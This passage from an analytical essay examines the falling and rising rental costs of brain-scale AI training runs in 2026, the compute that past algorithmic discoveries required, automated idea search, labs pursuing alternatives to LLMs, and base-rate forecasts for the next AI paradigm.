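Rental prices for these chips have changed a lot. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that the B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November. The older H100 rose less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

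| Chip, date and source of the rent | Rent per hour | Cost of 3e23 FLOP, 16-bit | Cost, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $354,000 | $177,000 |
| B200, early March 2026 (Tunguz) | $2.31 | $214,000 | $107,000 |
| H100, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $490,000 | $245,000 |
| H100, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $571,000 | $285,000 |
| B200, late November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $881,000 | $441,000 |
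| B300, late November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $1,005,000 | $502,000 |

These rents come from different indexes, some for one-year contracts and some for short rentals, so small differences between rows mean little. Rents also rose in figures from a single data provider, so mixing indexes does not explain the rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that, by this provider's figures, B200 rents had risen 120% since January, H200 rents 160% and H100 rents 35%.

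In early March a brain-scale run on B200s cost about $107,000 on paper, which was ahead of Greenblatt's schedule. By late November the same run on the same chips cost four times as much. The B300 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at 14 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would bring the cost down to about $160,000. But few developers have trained large models in 4-bit, and it would be unwise to add rounding errors to an untested learning algorithm.

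### Why rents rose while chips improved

Greenblatt's forecast implies that a dollar buys about 46% more computation each year. Epoch AI measured nearly the same rate for chip purchases from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 45% a year, or 49% after adjusting for inflation. At the inflation-adjusted rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

Over the three years in that trend, performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Some of the gain also doesn't help ordinary training, because Epoch AI rates each chip by its best number format. It rates the GB300, a version of the B300, at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, but that score depends on 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, the ratio is only about 1.55. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds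 slower progress over a longer period, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Part of that came from shrinking number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that leaves little room to shrink them further.

Better chips help renters only if the owners pass on the saving, and in 2026 they mostly didn't. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives October prices of $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200 at Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs. At those prices, a renter who switches to the newer B200 gets about 19% more computation per dollar, while a buyer, on Epoch AI's figures, gets 76% more from the closely related GB200.

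Supply and demand both pushed rents up. SemiAnalysis describes a surge in the use of AI agents and of image and video generators. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory cost them, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips (the H100's generation) at up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

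Electricity adds little to the cost of one run. A chip draws about a kilowatt, so 208,000 GPU-hours use about 208,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $21,000 at ten cents each, and newer chips need much less. The shortage of power matters because chips without a grid connection can't be rented.

### Is $30,000 by 2030 still likely?

On Greenblatt's schedule the run should cost about $115,000 in December 2026. The cheapest recent figure in the table is $285,000, two and a half times as much. The price would have to halve every 13 months to fall from $285,000 to $30,000 by mid-2030. If it follows Epoch AI's trend since 2023, it will reach $30,000 in mid-2032, and at the slower long-run pace in early 2035.

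These dates assume that today's chip scarcity is permanent, which is probably too pessimistic. Renting an H100 for a year at $2.74 an hour costs $24,000, nearly the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as its purchase price in 2025. Owners also pay for servers, buildings and power, but margins like these attract new supply. If B200 rents returned to their March 2026 level, the forecast would be back on schedule even without better chips.

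The GPU rental market shows a few signs of easing. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now rents out computing power at scale, cut its Blackwell rents for small clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Analysts at New Street Research don't see this as a collapse, since it only brings small customers closer to what large ones already pay. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and still rising for large ones. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, rents are falling for clusters of the size that most brain-scale runs need.

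A two-year delay in the price decline only slightly weakens an argument about the 2030s. It casts more doubt on the idea that runs will keep getting cheaper on a predictable schedule, since their price evidently depends on demand for the same chips.

### How many runs the money buys

| Price per run | Runs for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $30,000 (Greenblatt's forecast for 2030) | 33,000 |
| $200,000 (his figure for 2025) | 5,000 |
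| $285,000 (H100, 8-bit, October 2026) | 3,500 |
| $417,000 (H100, 16-bit, at $2 an hour) | 2,400 |
| $881,000 (B200, 16-bit, November 2026) | 1,100 |

Earlier generations of AI researchers would have found even the last row extravagant. The training run for Grok 4 used as much computation as about 1,700 brain-scale runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If it did nothing else, it could complete a brain-scale run every eight minutes on average, or 63,000 a year.

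The leading companies could therefore easily afford to search at this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of that would pay for about 350 runs a quarter at $285,000 each.

A university group with a $1 million grant could afford three runs. It might do better to use a public supercomputer. Isambard-AI, a British machine for researchers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and could finish a run in about 38 hours if its other users agreed to free up the whole machine.

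### What the hourly rent leaves out

Small customers can't always rent chips for nine days. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that short-term capacity had sold out and that half of the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s available, even for a customer who wanted only 64. Most large providers prefer to lease for at least a year. At March's prices, renting 64 H100s for a year costs $1.3 million, which is enough for between two and three runs in 16-bit arithmetic, or five in 8-bit. A start-up could afford that, but each run would take months, so a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next would learn very slowly.

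The assumption that GPUs will run at 40% of full speed is another problem, because engineers reach that figure with designs that suit GPUs, chiefly ones that multiply large tables of numbers. An algorithm more like the brain, in which few neurons are active at any moment and each connection changes on its own schedule, might run at only 4%, which would make the experiment ten times as expensive. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed or fail because of how well it fits existing hardware.

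Memory may be harder to get than speed. A network with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, would need about 1,600 terabytes during training with the usual methods, which store some 16 bytes per parameter. Nvidia's new eight-GPU Rubin server holds 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, so the network would fill about 700 servers, or 5,600 GPUs. According to Musk, rents for clusters of that size are still rising. Gwern's proposed network would face this memory limit at full size. The $200,000 figure fits a network of a few tens of billions of parameters trained on a great deal of data.

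### Who is trying something else

Several new companies have enough money for hundreds or thousands of these runs. The largest is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024. It had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without a product or a published method, so counting it as an alternative to LLMs is partly a guess. The guess has some support, because Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that today's models generalise far worse than people do, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

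Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He wants AI to learn a "world model", an internal simulation it can use for planning. His method trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what happens next in a video, rather than every pixel or word, so that it can ignore details nobody could predict. Before he left, his colleagues at Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 (2025), which they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. This shows that the method can plan with little robot data, but a million hours is more than a hundred years of video, so it doesn't show that the method learns as efficiently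 as a child.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about $1 billion in 2026. He wants AI to learn by trial and error instead of from human text. AlphaZero is the best evidence that this can work, but it had the exact rules of each game, a simulator that could play millions of games and a clear result at the end of each one. Someone starting a company has none of these, and a single attempt takes years.

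Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that raised $180 million in January 2026, comes closest to fitting the argument from cheap brain-scale runs. Its founders want to train capable models on far less data and treat the brain as proof that this is possible. The $180 million would pay for about 630 runs at $285,000 each if none of it went to staff.

Projects that copy the brain more closely are much smaller. The Thousand Brains Project, led by Jeff Hawkins and funded partly by the Gates Foundation, builds a system from many copies of one learning module, modelled on the repeating units of the cortex. The system moves a sensor over an object and learns its shape from a few views. Its developers have tested it on a standard set of 77 household objects, a much easier test than scientific or business work. The project needs far less than 3e23 FLOP.

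The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a brain-inspired idea has worked. In 2025, a 27-million-parameter version scored 32% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, after training on about 1,000 tasks. Sapient credited the model's two linked networks, which work at different speeds, as parts of the brain do. The ARC Prize Foundation then replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size and got nearly the same score. Most of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly. The foundation could check this because the experiment was tiny, whereas the same check on a brain-scale run would cost another few hundred thousand dollars.

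### Do LLMs crowd out the alternatives?

Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes together raised a little over $5 billion in these rounds, about half of what Anthropic spent on computation in one quarter. The large companies also do some research on other approaches, but they don't publish how much computation that research gets.

Sutskever argues that the comparison exaggerates the gap. Large companies use much of their computation to serve customers and put much of their research effort into products, so what they have left for new ideas is closer to what his own company has. The arithmetic partly supports him. A laboratory that spends $500 million on runs costing $285,000 each gets about 1,750 of them, or 35 for each of 50 researchers, and few researchers have that many ideas worth testing at full scale.

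Higher rents are a minor problem for such a laboratory, but they matter more to a group with $1 million, which could afford five 8-bit runs in October 2025 and three a year later. LLM companies contribute directly to the increase. SemiAnalysis notes that they keep renewing leases on old H100 clusters that would otherwise return to the market. There may soon be a test of whether releasing chips lowers rents. CafeF reports that Anthropic might give up about 50,000 H200s that it rents from SpaceX in 2027, though neither company has confirmed it. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so that cluster alone could do a brain-scale run every four hours. SpaceX is already offering it to others, but not at a steep discount. It is asking about $5 per GPU-hour, or roughly $1 million per 16-bit run.

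LLM development has also funded most of what the alternatives use. Orders from LLM companies financed the chips and data centres, and their engineers improved the software for running thousands of GPUs together. The founders of the new laboratories built their reputations at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and investors would probably not have given them $1 billion before ChatGPT. Researchers are harder to share than hardware, because someone who can invent a learning algorithm can earn a fortune by making LLMs slightly better, and won't become available again after a year as a leased GPU does.

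Future GPU rents depend on which kind of plateau occurs. If LLMs keep selling well and only lack some ability, a brain-scale run may stay above $100,000 for years. If progress stalls and customers lose interest, rents could fall quickly. Runs would then be very cheap, though money for alternatives to LLMs might be scarce too. Rents also fell quickly after the 2023 shortage, and IntuitionLabs, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the rent for an H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 by February 2026.

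## How much computation past discoveries needed

The experiments that produced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, used about 4e19 FLOP in total. That is less than a seven-thousandth of the computation in a brain-scale run, and it would cost about $40 at October 2026 rental prices.

The argument for the 2030s assumes that people find ideas faster when they can afford many brain-scale runs of 3e23 FLOP. If the transformer is typical, good ideas need far less computation than that, and its price stopped being an obstacle long ago. If it isn't typical, some ideas may need even more than 3e23 FLOP before anyone can see that they work.

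### Barnett's catalogue

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) collected 36 ideas that Meta and DeepSeek used in the first, text-predicting stage of training for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for strict limits on AI development, and he wanted to know whether a legal cap on computation would slow the search for better algorithms. He chose these two models because they were among the best open models of their day and their makers had described the training in detail. For each idea, he estimated the total computation used for all the models in the original paper, including the comparison runs, and noted how fast the hardware was.

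Half of the 36 ideas took less than 1e21 FLOP each, which is under 1/300 of a brain-scale run. Another 17 took between 1e21 and 3e23 FLOP each. Only one took more, a method from Meta that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. Together, the 36 ideas took about 1.5e24 FLOP, or five brain-scale runs.

Barnett concludes that about half of the ideas would have been possible even under a severe limit, whether a cap at the computation used to train GPT-2 or one of eight H100s per developer.

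Nine of the ideas needed almost no computation, but most of those nine still needed many chips. These methods spread a large training run over the chips without changing the result, so engineers can check them in a few training steps. For one such method, Nvidia's engineers used hardware about as fast as 350 H100s.

| Idea | Hardware | FLOP | Compared with 3e23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition (2012) | Two gaming cards | 5e17 | 1/600,000 |
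| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2015) | About 2% of one H100 | 9e18 | 1/33,000 |
| Transformer (2017) | Eight P100s, about 8% of one H100 | 4e19 | 1/7,500 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a transformer's main step (2022) | About 2.5 H100s | 6e20 | 1/480 |
| Chinchilla scaling law (2022) | No figure | 1.05e23 | 1/3 |
| Multi-head latent attention, a way to save memory (2024) | No figure | 1.6e23 | 1/2 |
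| Multi-token prediction (2024) | No figure | 3.9e23 | 1.3 times |

AlexNet, the program that started the deep learning boom, isn't in the catalogue. Its row is an estimate based on training with 1.2 million photographs, each shown about 90 times at roughly 4 billion operations per showing. The other rows use Barnett's figures. The early ideas took little computation even for their time. In 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, DeepMind used over 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaGo Zero, thousands of times as much as the transformer needed.

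Later ideas took more computation to develop. Excluding the nine ideas that needed almost none, the computation used for a new idea in the catalogue grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. Barnett estimates that computation per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing an idea also nearly doubled annually. On this trend, the typical idea of 2028 will take 1e24 FLOP, enough for more than three brain-scale runs. Part of the growth probably comes from researchers using whatever hardware they have, since a laboratory with 1,000 GPUs has no reason to use only eight. But the early ideas may also have been easier to find. If so, falling prices offset only some of the rising difficulty, at least until a new paradigm makes easy ideas available again.

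The catalogue gives some support to the claim that more people can take part in research when runs need less compute. University researchers contributed 6 of the 18 ideas that took less than 1e21 FLOP and only 1 of the 18 that took more. Meta and DeepSeek may have cited their own staff too readily, and those in-house ideas were mostly above that threshold. Without them, the counts are 6 of 17 and 1 of 10. The difference remains, but with numbers this small it is only weak evidence.

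### Failed and overlooked ideas

Barnett's list covers only ideas that ended up in a successful LLM, and only the experiments that their inventors published. It leaves out abandoned attempts, the earlier work that each idea built on, and most of the later tests at larger scale. Those later tests can add a lot of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed their Chinchilla result by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.9e23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so Barnett's figure of 1.05e23 FLOP for Chinchilla can't include that run.

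Nobody knows how many ideas fail for each one that works. If researchers try 100 ideas at 1e21 FLOP each before one works, the search uses 1e23 FLOP, less than a single brain-scale run. If each idea instead needs a brain-scale run of 3e23 FLOP, the search uses 100 times that.

Ideas that people wrongly rejected are harder to correct for. Someone may have tried an idea in a small experiment, seen no benefit and dropped it, even though it would have worked well in a larger one. Researchers could easily have dropped multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs, for this reason. Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that when researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit wasn't obvious. Developers of much larger models, such as Google's PaLM, later relied on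 it.

Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Filtering the training data may be an example. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps when computation is limited, but that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

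Controlled experiments can measure how the benefit of an idea changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. In a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same loss.

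Most components made little difference. A newer rule for how artificial neurons respond to their inputs made training 1.17 times as efficient, a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient, and the modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, made it 1.67 times as efficient. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from all the improvements Gundlach's team tested, including the step from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than a real Model T because the other parts no longer fit, and a tester would then give the modern engine too much credit.

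Some improvements were too hard to test at this size. They include better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Adding published estimates for these brings the total to about 76-fold, still short by a factor of 290.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the loss of each followed a simple law:

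loss − 1.9 = A / Cᵃ

Here C is the computation used for training, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Ten times as much computation therefore removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of a transformer's, and the gap widens with every further factor of ten. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

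The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, because its advantage over the older method grows with the computation used. Extending the two curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. At 1.3e22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023, all the improvements together come to 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law account for 88% of that total. The smaller improvements to the transformer since 2017 barely changed its exponent, so they save about the same share of computation at any scale. Mixture-of-experts may be an exception. Forethought cites one paper's estimate of a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and another's of a 20-fold gain at 1e20. Both papers found that the gain grows with scale, though their estimates of its size conflict.

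These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP, and the largest on LSTMs less than 1e17, so the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues show that if the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total for 2023 would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the original 22,000.

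The study is also evidence that small experiments can reveal an idea whose advantage grows with scale. The final runs took three days on eight old GPUs, less than a thousandth of the computation in a brain-scale run, and the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM. By comparing several model sizes, the team could also see that the transformer's lead was growing. A researcher can choose the better of two designs without knowing how large its advantage will eventually be, as long as it comes out ahead in the small runs.

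### An advantage that small runs hide

The Chinchilla law would have been much harder to spot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra computation into a larger network. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues advised them to increase the network and the data about equally. For a run of 3e23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 500 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives 24 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens.

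Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much more efficient the Chinchilla rule is, assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct:

| Computation in the run (FLOP) | Advantage of the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 1e19 | None |
| 1e20 | 1.2 times |
| 1e21 | 1.8 times |
| 1e22 | 3.4 times |
| 3e23 | 11 times |
| 1e26 | 130 times |

At 1e20 FLOP, more than the whole transformer paper used, a researcher could easily mistake the advantage for luck or better tuning. At brain scale, a developer who follows Kaplan's rule wastes over 90% of the computation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the rule sooner because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

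3e23 FLOP is therefore enough to make the benefit obvious for both of the ideas behind most of the reconstructed gain. The answer is less clear for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model has to solve some of the problems by chance before it can learn from its successes, and Epoch AI thinks this kind of training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Some models with only 1.5 billion parameters can now benefit from it. Alibaba trained one of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on more than 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 2e23 FLOP. Brain scale therefore seems roughly enough for this idea too, although that figure doesn't include the computation of the other models that wrote some of Alibaba's training data.

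These examples all come from LLMs, and an undiscovered algorithm could behave differently. Forethought mentions that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. A macaque has about a thirteenth as many neurons as a person. If size explains most of the difference, an experimenter who built a perfect macaque-sized network would see an animal's intelligence but no mathematical ability. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation is so wide that a run of 3e23 FLOP might be well above or well below the size at which the important abilities appear.

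### Ideas, taste and computation

Researchers disagree about whether discoveries are limited by computation or by people. In an early OpenAI email that later became public, Ilya Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly and considered running many experiments much less useful. If he is right, a few enormous runs are more useful than thousands of small ones. The scarcest skill is then research taste, the ability to judge which idea deserves an enormous run, because a wrong choice can tie up the largest cluster for months. A small test of one idea also can't show whether it works alongside the dozens of others in a real training system.

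Sutskever placed the emphasis differently in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that AlexNet's inventors used two GPUs and the transformer's used no more than 64 GPUs of the time. Research needs some computation, he said, but it is far from obvious that it needs the largest amounts ever used. He thought that scaling had drawn everyone into doing the same thing and left the field with more companies than ideas. This view suits his company, which has less hardware than its rivals, but Barnett's figures support him on the history. His two statements are compatible if large runs matter most while people are improving a method that works, and ideas matter most once the method stops improving. In a plateau, cheaper runs would mainly help people who already have new ideas to test.

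Josephson gives computation a larger role. His team at the University of Chicago took a small version of GPT-2, added three improvements that work at any scale, and got a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. He estimates the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to ideas that need a lot of computation to show their value, and infers that whoever has that much computation has a large advantage in finding them.

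Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now run even their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which he thinks is enough to identify promising ideas without constant full-scale runs. A brain-scale run of 3e23 FLOP fits his description, since 300 H100s would finish it in about a month. So even someone who believes that the best ideas need large experiments can accept that this is a useful size.

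Forethought groups scale-dependent ideas into pools by the size of training run at which they start to help. Researchers can start exploring a pool once the largest runs reach that size, and they explore it more thoroughly as more of them can afford such runs. More computation also makes up for poor research taste. Even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM today, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and nobody could overlook either result.

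On this account, a few companies could start searching the pool of ideas that take 3e23 FLOP to find around 2020, and falling prices have let more people search it since. This is probably the best theoretical support for the argument from cheap runs, because it explains why an idea might go unnoticed for years and then turn up once many people can run experiments of the right size. But it gives no reason to think the ideas LLMs lack are in this pool. They could be in one that takes smaller experiments and has been searched badly, or in one that takes larger experiments only the richest companies can afford.

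### Would a different algorithm follow the same pattern?

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress in LLMs probably comes from better data. Epoch AI guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would have fallen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different. Better training text could account for part of the gain, and so could distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. With distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier Google model, while using 3% of the computation.

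Byrnes works through a small case, the open-source model nanochat. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |

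These are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, and he says he didn't check them closely. More broadly, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

Byrnes cares about this because of an older dispute. Some people think that when researchers try to do something in machine learning, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Others expect them to need thousands of person-years to find a very large number of improvements. Byrnes holds the first view and thinks the history of LLMs weakly supports it. He expects a brain-like paradigm to improve even faster, partly because researchers could test each change quickly.

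Researchers can test a new algorithm quickly only if it already works well in small runs. The transformer did, but a researcher with one graphics card would get almost no evidence that a method like the Chinchilla rule works. Testing also can't start until someone has thought of the algorithm, and researchers had been using LSTMs for 20 years by the time the transformer appeared.

### Letting a computer search

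If many small experiments are useful, a computer could also choose which ones to run. In an early attempt in 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had a program design neural networks by trial and error, using 800 GPUs for four weeks, or more than 500,000 GPU-hours. The following year, eight researchers designed the transformer by hand and tested it on one machine with eight GPUs.

Newer systems have an LLM suggest the changes, which makes the search less random. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, describe one they built at Meta. In their language-model experiment, GPT-5.5 edited the training code of a small model with 185 million parameters. The system first tried each change on 2% or 5% of the training data. A promising change got a full run on 97 billion tokens only if it also helped in at least two of four other small tests and in two runs on about 10%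 of the data. For comparison, a simpler search tried every change on the full data.

Both searches had the same total GPU time. The system that screened ideas in small runs made 39 full runs, and 13 of them improved accuracy by at least 1%. The simpler search made 70 full runs, and none of them improved accuracy by that much.

Meta doesn't allow the team to publish exact GPU-hours, but a complete search took "thousands" for language models, hundreds for reinforcement learning and tens for predicting how long people watch videos. A brain-scale run takes about 208,000 GPU-hours on chips of the same speed, enough for at least 20 of the language-model searches. Each full training run within a search used about 1.1e20 FLOP.

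The discoveries were modest. The best one was to average saved copies of the model from the last fifth of training, which raised the average score on seven tests from about 40.3% to 41.3%. This was a variation on a technique that other researchers had published in 2018. The rest were mostly adjustments to the optimiser and to how the model encodes word order.

The project also provides rare data on how often an idea that passes small tests goes on to pass a larger one:

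| Task | Passed the larger test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models that handle images and text | 57 of 61 | 93% |
| Predicting watch time | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Language models | 13 of 39 | 33% |
| Ranking recommendations | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 of 12 | 17% |

Peng and colleagues set a different pass mark for each task, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The reinforcement-learning result is the most discouraging, because the best new method improved the small-scale score by 32% but solved 23.1% of fresh programming problems, slightly fewer than the unmodified method's 23.3%. In the language-model search, the full runs used only 20 to 50 times as much data as the small ones. A brain-scale run would use 3,000 times as much computation as a 1e20 FLOP run, and small tests may well be less predictive across that larger gap.

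A search like this starts from a working program and a score that rises when a change helps. Someone looking for a new paradigm may have neither. Google's AutoML-Zero project came closer to that situation in 2020. Its researchers gave a program little more than basic mathematical operations and let it assemble learning algorithms by mutation and selection. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method for training them, but only on very simple image tasks, where each partial improvement raised the score. Researchers could probably design a score for continual learning, such as how much a model improves at a job over a month, and search for changes that raise it. It is hard to say what a score would measure for the ability to form new concepts, which Benson-Tilsen says models lack.

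## Forecasts from base rates

A forecaster can also ask how long advances of this kind have taken before, without considering how AI works or what a training run costs. Scott Alexander did this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He was answering people who say that LLMs can never become AGI, and that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but disputes that this makes it too far off to worry about.

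### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the wait for AGI depends on how much of the technology has to be new. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then asks where AGI would branch off from this family tree. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain does, and probably deep learning. LeCun, for example, thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so on his view the field needs another advance about as big as the transformer.

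Alexander estimates dates using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the law with a sign beside a geyser that gives the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last was ten minutes ago, but if it was 100,000 years ago, walking past in the final hour before the next one would be a remarkable coincidence.

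The arithmetic needs one assumption, which is that today is a random moment in the wait between the last breakthrough and the next. Suppose *a* years have passed. The next breakthrough comes within *t* more years only if the whole wait is shorter than *a* + *t*, and in that case more than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of it is already over. The chance that a random moment falls that late is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

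This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed. It equals one quarter when t = a/3. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so for an advance as big, the median is nine more years and the 25th percentile is three. For one as big as deep learning, the figures are 16 years and a little over five. He concludes that even people who insist that a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

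The end of 2035 was 9.6 years away when the essay came out, so the chance of a transformer-sized advance by then is 9.6/18.6, or 52%. The same formula gives much lower numbers with an earlier starting date:

| Starting point | Years elapsed | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 52% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 38% |
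| Start of AI research (1956) | 70 | 2049 | 2096 | 12% |
| Digital computing (mid-1940s) | 80 | 2053 | 2106 | 11% |

The first two rows measure the wait for another big idea, while the 1956 row measures the wait for AGI itself, which nobody has built in 70 years of trying. The last row comes from a reader who thinks that the brain is efficient because it is analogue, and that AGI would therefore need a bigger change than the digital computer was. Another reader noted that modern humans have lived without AGI for 300,000 years and put its arrival in the year 302026.

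### Objections to the rule

Lindy's law sets the median wait for a new paradigm equal to the time since the last one, which would have given some strange forecasts in the past. Five minutes after the release of GPT-1, the median wait would have been five minutes. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the law would have put the next breakthrough 40 years away in 2007 and one year away in 2011. Deep learning arrived in 2010 and the transformer in 2017.

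Defenders of the rule replied that it is meant only for people who know nothing else. A video game player who is waiting for a rare item, but doesn't know how rare it is, should expect a longer remaining wait the longer the item fails to appear. But people do know other things about AI, including more than one past breakthrough, and Alexander's calculation uses only the date of the latest.

One reader suggested modelling breakthroughs as random events with a steady average rate. Alexander's list has three of roughly the right size since 1956, in 1967, 2010 and 2017. That is an average of one every 23 years, which gives a 34% chance of another by the end of 2035. Readers complained that he had left out backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. Including it raises the chance to 42%. Both results are fairly close to Alexander's,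 so the odd behaviour of Lindy's law matters less than the choice of which breakthroughs to count.

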